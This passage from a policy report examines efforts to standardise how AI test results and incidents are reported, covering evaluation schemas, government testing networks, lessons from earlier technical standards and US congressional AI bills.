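Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported a model's score on the same test. The outside parties supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. This fits the pattern in system cards, where companies publish many results but choose which details to include. However, many of the scores came from leaderboards. A leaderboard that copies a developer's score may leave out a temperature given in the developer's own paper, and Reuel and colleagues would have counted it as missing.

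The 96.5 percent figure may also overstate the problem. Temperature has no effect on a test that only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, because the model generates no text. By November 2026 the project's website counted only the settings that apply to each test, and 78 percent of 134,652 scores still lacked at least one of them, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*. The sample had grown a lot, so the fall from 96.5 percent doesn't show that reporting improved.

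When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the 5 percent threshold is the same however few questions a test has. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with the same setup will differ by more than 5 points about 44 percent of the time.

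### Forms for describing a test

Every Eval Ever mainly describes a run of a test and does not establish whether the test is good. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire of 27 questions about the test itself, covering who made it and when, what it measures, where its data came from, how it is scored, and how far its results can be trusted.

The Meta researchers filled in the form for three well-known tests, including MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses the model GPT-4 to judge which of two answers is better. According to the form, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80 percent of the time and favours certain writing styles, and MT-Bench is unsuitable for assessing safety because it doesn't test for harmful answers. A model's MT-Bench rating doesn't include any of this information.

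STREAM (2025) is a checklist of what a developer's report should disclose about dangerous-capability tests, starting with those for chemical and biological weapons. Reuel and colleagues list it among reporting frameworks that cover part of the problem and don't define a schema for the data from a run. STREAM could make a system card's section on these tests more complete, but a program would still have to extract the results from prose.

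Like datasheets, both forms need someone to write the answers. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have rarely adopted such documentation because it repeats work they have already done for model and system cards. Their method extracts the information automatically, so it scales better. But it can only extract what somebody has published, and almost nobody had published a test plan before running the test.

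### Joint tests by governments

Ten government bodies work together on evaluation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has since concentrated on the science of evaluation.

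Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the first, they used two harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to discuss how such tools could work together. They documented their methods, which let them compare approaches and discuss how the differences affected the results. The second looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of this test as building shared ways to test agents.

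Members of the network met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions. After a meeting in Seoul, the network published fuller advice in *Best Practice* (2026) on tests that a program scores without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the judge. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the advice is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

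NIST, the US standards agency, has its own draft on the subject, NIST AI 800-2. NIST wrote it mainly for the technical staff who run tests, and took comments until 31 March 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported. In a series of posts by network members, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

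All of this is advice on good practice. No government body appears to have adopted a common schema for safety results, and neither NIST nor the network seems to require one. Two institutes could follow the same advice and still publish reports that a program can't compare, for example if one gives the sampling temperature in a table and the other in a footnote.

The institutes and the wider field may arrive at a shared way to run tests before they have a shared way to report them. Inspect came from a government institute, and the network used it in its first joint test. Hugging Face uses Inspect's format to describe how to run the tests on Community Evals, and the Drupal proposal follows Inspect's division between tasks and scoring. If all the network's members used Inspect, their logs would have the same layout without any negotiation over a reporting format, much as the popularity of Esri's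 software spread the shapefile. Results from other harnesses, including the laboratories' own, would still not share that layout.

### The terms for outside assessors

Some safety tests need access that only the developer can give, such as access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The developer's terms then affect what the public learns. Anthropic and OpenAI set out new terms in late 2026.

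Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

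These terms are more open than letting the company decide whether a report is published at all. A common format could make them easier to judge, but only if it recorded why information was missing. A record might lack the sampling temperature because the tester forgot to write it down or because the developer removed it as confidential. A value for "withheld at the developer's request" would distinguish the two cases and let readers count each company's redactions. Recording when testing ended and when the report was published would show how long publication was delayed.

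The agreed scope of an assessment is harder to record. If an assessor tests a model's cybersecurity skills and nobody tests whether it deceives its users, the database will contain a complete record of the cybersecurity test and nothing about deception. Readers would need a list of the tests that the company and the assessor agreed on, ideally published before the results.

### Missing settings and poor tests

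With a few extra fields, a common record can explain the gap between LLaMA's two MMLU scores by listing the harness and version used for each. It can also stop a program from comparing perplexity per token with perplexity per word, and show that two agents used different scaffolds. Sometimes the record shows a problem but not its cause. The hashes revealed that two runs had used different product pairs, but the researchers had to rerun the test with old software to find out why.

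A shared result format can't make two tests measure the same thing. Bordes and colleagues point out that two tests of "reasoning capability" may use incompatible definitions of it. Safety tests can have the same problem. Lab A might measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests when users ask once, and Lab B might measure it when users keep asking over 20 turns. If both report a 95 percent refusal rate, Lab B's result is probably more reassuring. A good record would show that one test had a single turn and the other had 20, but it wouldn't show how Lab A's model would respond to repeated requests, and no converter could calculate that.

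A complete record can also describe a bad test. A model might be able to answer half of a 100-question exam correctly without having seen any of the questions. If it saw 30 of them with their answers during training, it might get those 30 right along with 35 of the other 70, and score 65 instead of 50. That error is as large as the gap between LLaMA's scores, even though every field in the record could be correct. A factsheet has a place to mention the risk of leaked questions, but somebody still has to investigate whether any leaked.

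A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean only that the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42 percent of the research tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78 percent with Claude Code. If the tasks had been cyberattacks and the testers had tried only CORE-Agent, even a perfectly documented result would have understated the model's success rate by almost half. A common format would let other testers see which scaffold the first group used and try a better one, if the developer gave them access to the model.

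## 2019–2026: what AI policy writers drew from earlier standards

AI policy writers were already drawing lessons from older standards in 2019, before most of today's AI databases and schemas existed. They agree that AI needs more common rules but disagree about timing. Some want governments and laboratories to settle definitions and formats soon, before each has invested heavily in its own. Others would let people build and test first, then have a standards body approve what works. Most of them discuss standards for how developers behave as well as how they record things, so some of their advice applies less well to test results and incident reports.

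### Cihon's network and enforced standards

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that AI researchers should work through existing international standards bodies. For AI, these are mainly ISO, which works with the IEC, and the IEEE, an engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi. These bodies have long experience of getting experts to agree, often by making a small change to the text that satisfies an objector. Their standards also spread because World Trade Organization rules generally require member states to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, and because governments cite the standards in contracts. Cihon noted that the leading AI laboratories most worried about risk were "conspicuously absent" from the committees.

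Cihon separates standards by the incentives to follow them. A *network standard*, such as Wi-Fi, has network effects and needs no enforcement, as in the game with two formats. An *enforced standard*, such as a limit on pollution, costs the firm that follows it and benefits others. Cihon models enforced standards as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does.

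The invented payoffs below illustrate how reporting bad test results can work. In this example, a lab gains from public trust in the whole industry but gains more from looking safer than its rival. Each cell lists Lab 1's gain first.

| | Lab 2 reports every result | Lab 2 reports only good results |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 reports every result** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Lab 1 reports only good results** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

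If Lab 2 publishes its bad results, Lab 1 gets 6 by hiding its own and 4 by publishing them. If Lab 2 hides its bad results, Lab 1 gets 2 by hiding and 1 by publishing. Both labs therefore hide their bad results, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both published. A fine above 2 would make publishing the better choice in both cases. If auditors catch only one omission in four, the fine has to be above 8.

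Cihon's main example of an enforced standard that spread is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. By 2017 certifiers had issued more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification can cost over $100,000 per site. Firms pay because the certificate improves their standing with regulators. Cihon admits ISO 14001 hasn't solved the larger environmental problems, and expects AI standards to be only a partial solution too. Firms have less reason to adopt standards for work further from their products, so Cihon thinks safety rules for basic AI research would need a deliberate push.

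A schema for test results belongs in both of Cihon's categories. A lab that wants to reuse other people's results benefits from a common layout, but filling in the fields that make it look bad is against its interests. This may be why a schema such as Every Eval Ever can collect many published scores but lack the settings used to produce them.

### Lessons from banks, hard hats and nanoparticles

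*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reported on workshops that CSET and another American think tank held in 2022. At the workshops, specialists described how standards had developed for banks, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices.

Some of the lessons were about speed. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and workers or businesses challenged almost every one in court. NIST took four years to revise its voluntary cybersecurity framework, a pace Narayanan and colleagues considered too slow for AI. They expect the first version of any standard to be imperfect and recommend checking regularly whether it works.

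A lesson from banking is more directly relevant to formats. International rules let the largest banks choose, within a permitted range, how much of a certain kind of debt to hold. A workshop speaker said banks typically go to the limit because it is most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues advise standards writers to expect the same wherever firms gain from choosing one end of a range.

Developers have the same kind of choice over the number of attempts in an AI test. A model with a 20 percent chance of completing a cyberattack task on each try has an 89 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten tries, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.89. If a standard permitted anything from one to ten attempts, a developer could report 20 percent where a stricter tester would report 89. If the standard also required developers to report the number of attempts, they could still choose the number, but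 readers would be able to see it.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) examines nanomaterials, INSPIRE, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the internet. Google's charity, Google.org, funded the work. The paper uses *interoperability* to mean both software that works together and national rules that are consistent with each other. It recommends rules that can adapt, early agreement on definitions and measurements, verification instead of trust, and close work between engineers and regulators.

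Their nanomaterials case shows why a definition needs a method of measurement. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a substance as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories then classified identical materials differently because they used different instruments.

In an invented sample of 1,000 particles, 300 are smaller than 10 nanometres, 300 are between 10 and 100, and 400 are larger. An instrument that detects them all finds 60 percent in the range, so the sample counts as a nanomaterial. An instrument that misses everything below 10 nanometres finds only 300 of 700 in the range, or 43 percent, so the same sample doesn't count as one.

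NanoDefine, an EU project with 29 partners in 11 countries, later compared more than 40 measuring techniques, wrote standard procedures and built software to guide users through them. The software could accommodate the Commission's revised 2022 definition. AI labs that agree on what "refusal rate" means but not on how many times a user should ask are in roughly the same position as nanomaterials laboratories in 2011.

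Faveri and colleagues use the history of the telegraph to argue for verification, concluding that shared systems should not assume goodwill. Twenty nations agreed on common rules in 1865, and the system depended on their continued cooperation. In the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables and intercepted a secret German telegram that had passed along cables Britain controlled. The paper's advice is sound for AI reporting, but the audits behind ISO 14001 are a closer comparison than wartime sabotage for a company that leaves out a bad result.

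### Safety institutes as authors of standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a different starting point. Government AI safety institutes test models themselves, so they have technical staff that most national standards bodies lack, and as public bodies they have some official standing. The paper rates three ways for them to take part:

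| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Testing methods and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared terms, and standards that let systems work together |

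SC 42 scores low on responsiveness because ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years. They also sell most of their standards, which limits who can read them. The paper suggests that a small group of institutes could write a testing standard and then submit it to SC 42. OGC and ISO divided their work on map standards in much the same way.

The institutes have since moved away from this plan. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*). NIST's slides on AI standards (2026) list voluntary agreements that give the government access to models before release to test them for national security risks. Much of that work is hard to publish. The institutes' international network has issued advice on testing, but not a standard.

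Business groups would rather industry kept leading the development of standards. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns of overlapping and diverging AI standards and favours market-driven international ones that can support many kinds of government oversight.

### Agree early, or build first?

Faveri and colleagues make the strongest claim for early agreement. In their July 2025 article, *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, they wrote that connecting entrenched systems takes "considerably more effort" than standardising at the start. In the full report that November, they changed "considerably" to "exponentially". Their cases support only "considerably". Even the number of direct converters between formats grows only with the square of the number of formats, which is slower than exponential growth.

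People who favour building before setting standards can cite the early internet. ISO's committees designed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a model for connecting computer networks, and several European governments backed it. Meanwhile, American researchers built and used TCP/IP, the set of rules the internet still uses. The historian Andrew Russell, whom Faveri and colleagues cite, argued that the openness of the OSI process let opponents delay it. Working software helped TCP/IP win, but so did the US government, which adopted it on its own networks and favoured it in purchasing.

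Few of the historical cases belong entirely to one side:

| Case | In favour of agreeing early | In favour of building first |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, 1865 | Nations agreed while their networks were still growing | The networks already existed, so delegates knew what had to connect |
| SDTS | Committees worked for twelve years and still agreed on definitions that later formats lacked | The mandate began before the first profile or finished tests |
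| Shapefile | It spread without any place to define terms, and users still have to guess at them | Ordinary users had a working format within a few years |
| INSPIRE | Countries had already built separate systems, so conversion was expensive | Detailed rules locked agencies into ageing web services |
| Nanomaterials | Adding common measuring methods afterwards took a large project | The early definition was hard to apply because nobody had tested how to measure it |
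| FHIR | Hospitals' attachment to version 2 had held back its predecessor | The US government required it after many vendors had adopted it |

Faveri and colleagues draw two lessons from INSPIRE. They say that agreement came too late, because countries had already built incompatible systems, and that the specifications were too rigid, because they suited the technology of 2007. Both can be true, because agreement on what the data meant came late, while agreement on how to send it came too early and in too much detail.

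This suggests that people can usefully agree early on definitions and on the few facts every record needs, because a definition doesn't commit anyone to a particular technology. File layouts and software rules are generally better standardized after several groups have used them. Definitions need testing too, as the nanomaterials case shows. FHIR and STAC developed definitions and technical rules together by testing a small core with working software.

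Cihon advises AI laboratories to join standards committees soon, because arguments over AI standards may grow more contentious. But he suggests that some standards may do better if researchers first develop them independently and bring them to the committees later.

For test results, it is too late to agree on a standard before formats harden, since Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats in use. Incident reporting to governments is much newer, and California's requirement dates only from January 2026. The ISO committee drafting a list of incident fields therefore still has a chance to set a standard before formats harden. The risk, as with SDTS, is that the committee will finish its text before enough people have tried to use it.

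### Whether testing is too immature to standardise

Some industry figures and researchers think any standard for AI tests would be premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the science of testing AI systems "is in its infancy", and asked for funding to improve measurement. Abdu and Jacobs quote this as an example of how comparing AI with aircraft and cars can justify delaying regulation while keeping industry's technical experts at the centre.

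Abdu and Jacobs argue that a formal standard gets its authority from a process in which experts from different interests reach consensus. Most AI tests haven't been through such a process, and companies that sell AI help to design them, so treating the tests as standards gives them unwarranted authority. GPT-4's passing score on the American bar exam made headlines, for example, but practising law takes more than passing an exam. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that putting the tests through a standards process would be enough, because somebody would still have to choose whose harms to measure.

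Researchers have technical doubts as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that different tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple design choices. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is, and gives biosecurity as an area without an agreed test.

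These are good reasons not to fix one official test, but they don't apply to a standard way of recording how a lab ran its test. One lab might ask each dangerous question once, while another repeats it over 20 turns. A standard test would force both to use the same method, which might turn out to be the worse one, whereas a standard record would require each to state the number of turns. If researchers later found that single questions reveal little, they could search the records for single-question results and set them aside.

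*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification into layers. A common record can describe whatever procedures and metrics people now use, so people can adopt one before they agree on those layers.

Some evidence suggests that poor reporting is the more widespread complaint. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies and found that communication and reporting stood out as weak areas, while advice on carrying out tests properly was much less common. They infer that people in the field see the problem more as poor disclosure than as poor practice. This finding reflects what writers chose to discuss, not whether the tests are sound, and the review left out newer work on testing agents.

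The schema used to record test settings can also affect what testers report. One designed for exam questions may have no field for an agent's tools, so testers who use it will leave them out. But adding a field later is much easier than replacing an official test that regulators have written into law.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have proposed starting with drafts that can change. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), about research on the internal workings of models, responds to the objection that the field is too young for standards. It argues that early drafts will have faults but show where people disagree, and that if researchers wait, the work may become too varied to organise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests turning selected guidelines into formal requirements as the field matures. Its precedent is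 the TOP Guidelines on openness in scientific journals. A committee proposed them in 2015, thousands of journals and organisations adopted them, and a substantially revised version came out in 2025. AI developers would need revisions far more often than that.

### Where the analogy with older standards weakens

**Legal exposure.** An AI company that reports an incident creates a document that a regulator or an injured customer could use against it, whereas a mapping agency admits nothing by sharing road data. Banks had the same fear about FIRE, the common format for reporting financial incidents. Narayanan and colleagues propose that professional organisations collect reports on AI risks in a form that nobody can trace to a company. They also describe an OSHA service in which advisers visit small firms without telling inspectors what they find, and OSHA suspends inspections until the firm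 has fixed the problems.

Anonymous records are harder to combine. If three hospitals report harm from the same diagnostic model and the collector removes the model's name, nobody can tell whether the reports describe one flaw or three. A trusted collector could replace the name with a code that stays the same across reports, although a company with only one well-known product might still be easy to identify.

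Cihon argues that full openness about advanced AI could be dangerous, and that standards allow a useful partial openness. A lab can publicly commit to a safety standard, which tells others something about its practices without revealing its methods. Sharing test records is hardest for the most dangerous abilities. A complete record of a biological weapons test, for example, would include the prompts and the model's most useful answers. A format for these tests probably needs separate public and official versions, unlike GeoJSON, with some fields visible only to regulators or approved testers.

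**Test subjects that change.** A developer may update an AI model several times within months, whereas a river gauge measures the same river from year to year. Medical device regulators have some experience with products that change. In the United States, a company can often avoid full testing by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After several small changes, the device may differ a lot from the one that regulators assessed, a problem known as *predicate creep*.

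AI models could drift in the same way. A rule might exempt an update from retesting if it lowers the refusal rate for dangerous requests by less than one percentage point. A model that starts at 99 percent and loses 0.8 points in each of ten updates would end at 91 percent, and none of the updates would require a retest. It would then answer nine dangerous requests in a hundred instead of one. Narayanan and colleagues add that a system's behaviour can change with its surroundings even if nobody alters the system.

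A record should give the exact model version and the test date. The schema also needs to change quickly, because a company that releases a major model every four months would release 15 in the five years between typical ISO revisions.

Maps become more useful as more people copy them, but test questions lose value when they circulate because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and inflate the scores. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore calls for keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time.

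The format can be public even if the questions aren't. The hashes in Every Eval Ever let two testers confirm that they used the same question without publishing it. Outsiders still can't judge whether the question was good, so someone independent has to see it. This is another reason a common format can't replace audits.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, spread quickly without any mandate. It specifies how AI applications connect to outside tools and data, such as calendars and code repositories. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, although both compete with Anthropic. In December 2025, when the protocol was already popular, Anthropic handed control of it to a new, neutral foundation under the Linux Foundation.

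The protocol probably spread because, like a hub, it reduces the number of connections needed. Connecting five AI applications directly to 40 tools takes 200 connectors. If each application and each tool supports the protocol, it takes 45 pieces of software. OpenAI's users could use connectors written with Anthropic's products in mind, and their developers gained OpenAI's users. Companies could also adopt the protocol without disclosing anything embarrassing about their models.

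In Cihon's terms this is a network standard, and governments had little need to get involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* makes a similar point about the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. But building first left gaps. The protocol's first version didn't specify how a remote tool should check who was connecting to it, and Anthropic added rules about four months later.

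The laboratories agreed quickly on a standard for tool connections, even though that technology was also changing fast. This makes it harder to attribute slow agreement on safety reporting entirely to the pace of technology. Every company gained from joining the tool standard, but a lab that publishes its safety results in a comparable format mostly helps others, including its competitors.

### The proposals in Congress

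If companies won't adopt a common safety format for their own benefit, someone may have to require it, and members of the US Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over who should regulate AI. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. The bill called for uniform national standards on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its requirements included model cards, and larger developers would have heavier duties.

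None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). It gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

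According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three leading proposals by early December were a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

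Requiring every developer to report doesn't ensure that their reports share a format. California's legislature asked for "standardized" reporting but let each developer write its safety report in its own terms. Congress could put the fields in the statute, as New York did with its four-item incident form, but would then need another law to change them. It could instead let the new regulator choose a format and update it. The Commerce Department already includes NIST, which approved SDTS. A regulator could avoid repeating the mistake of the SDTS mandate by first running trials with several developers, then requiring only the fields they filled in consistently.

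Even the bill without binding safety standards could support such a format, because a rule can require a developer to report how it ran a test without setting a passing score. The state forms would remain, but New York can accept equivalent federal reports, so a federal form that included New York's four items could save companies some duplicate work.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, or mid-2028 if Congress passed it in early 2027. ISO aims to publish its list of incident fields in October 2027. If it meets that date, a new regulator could adopt the list instead of writing another.
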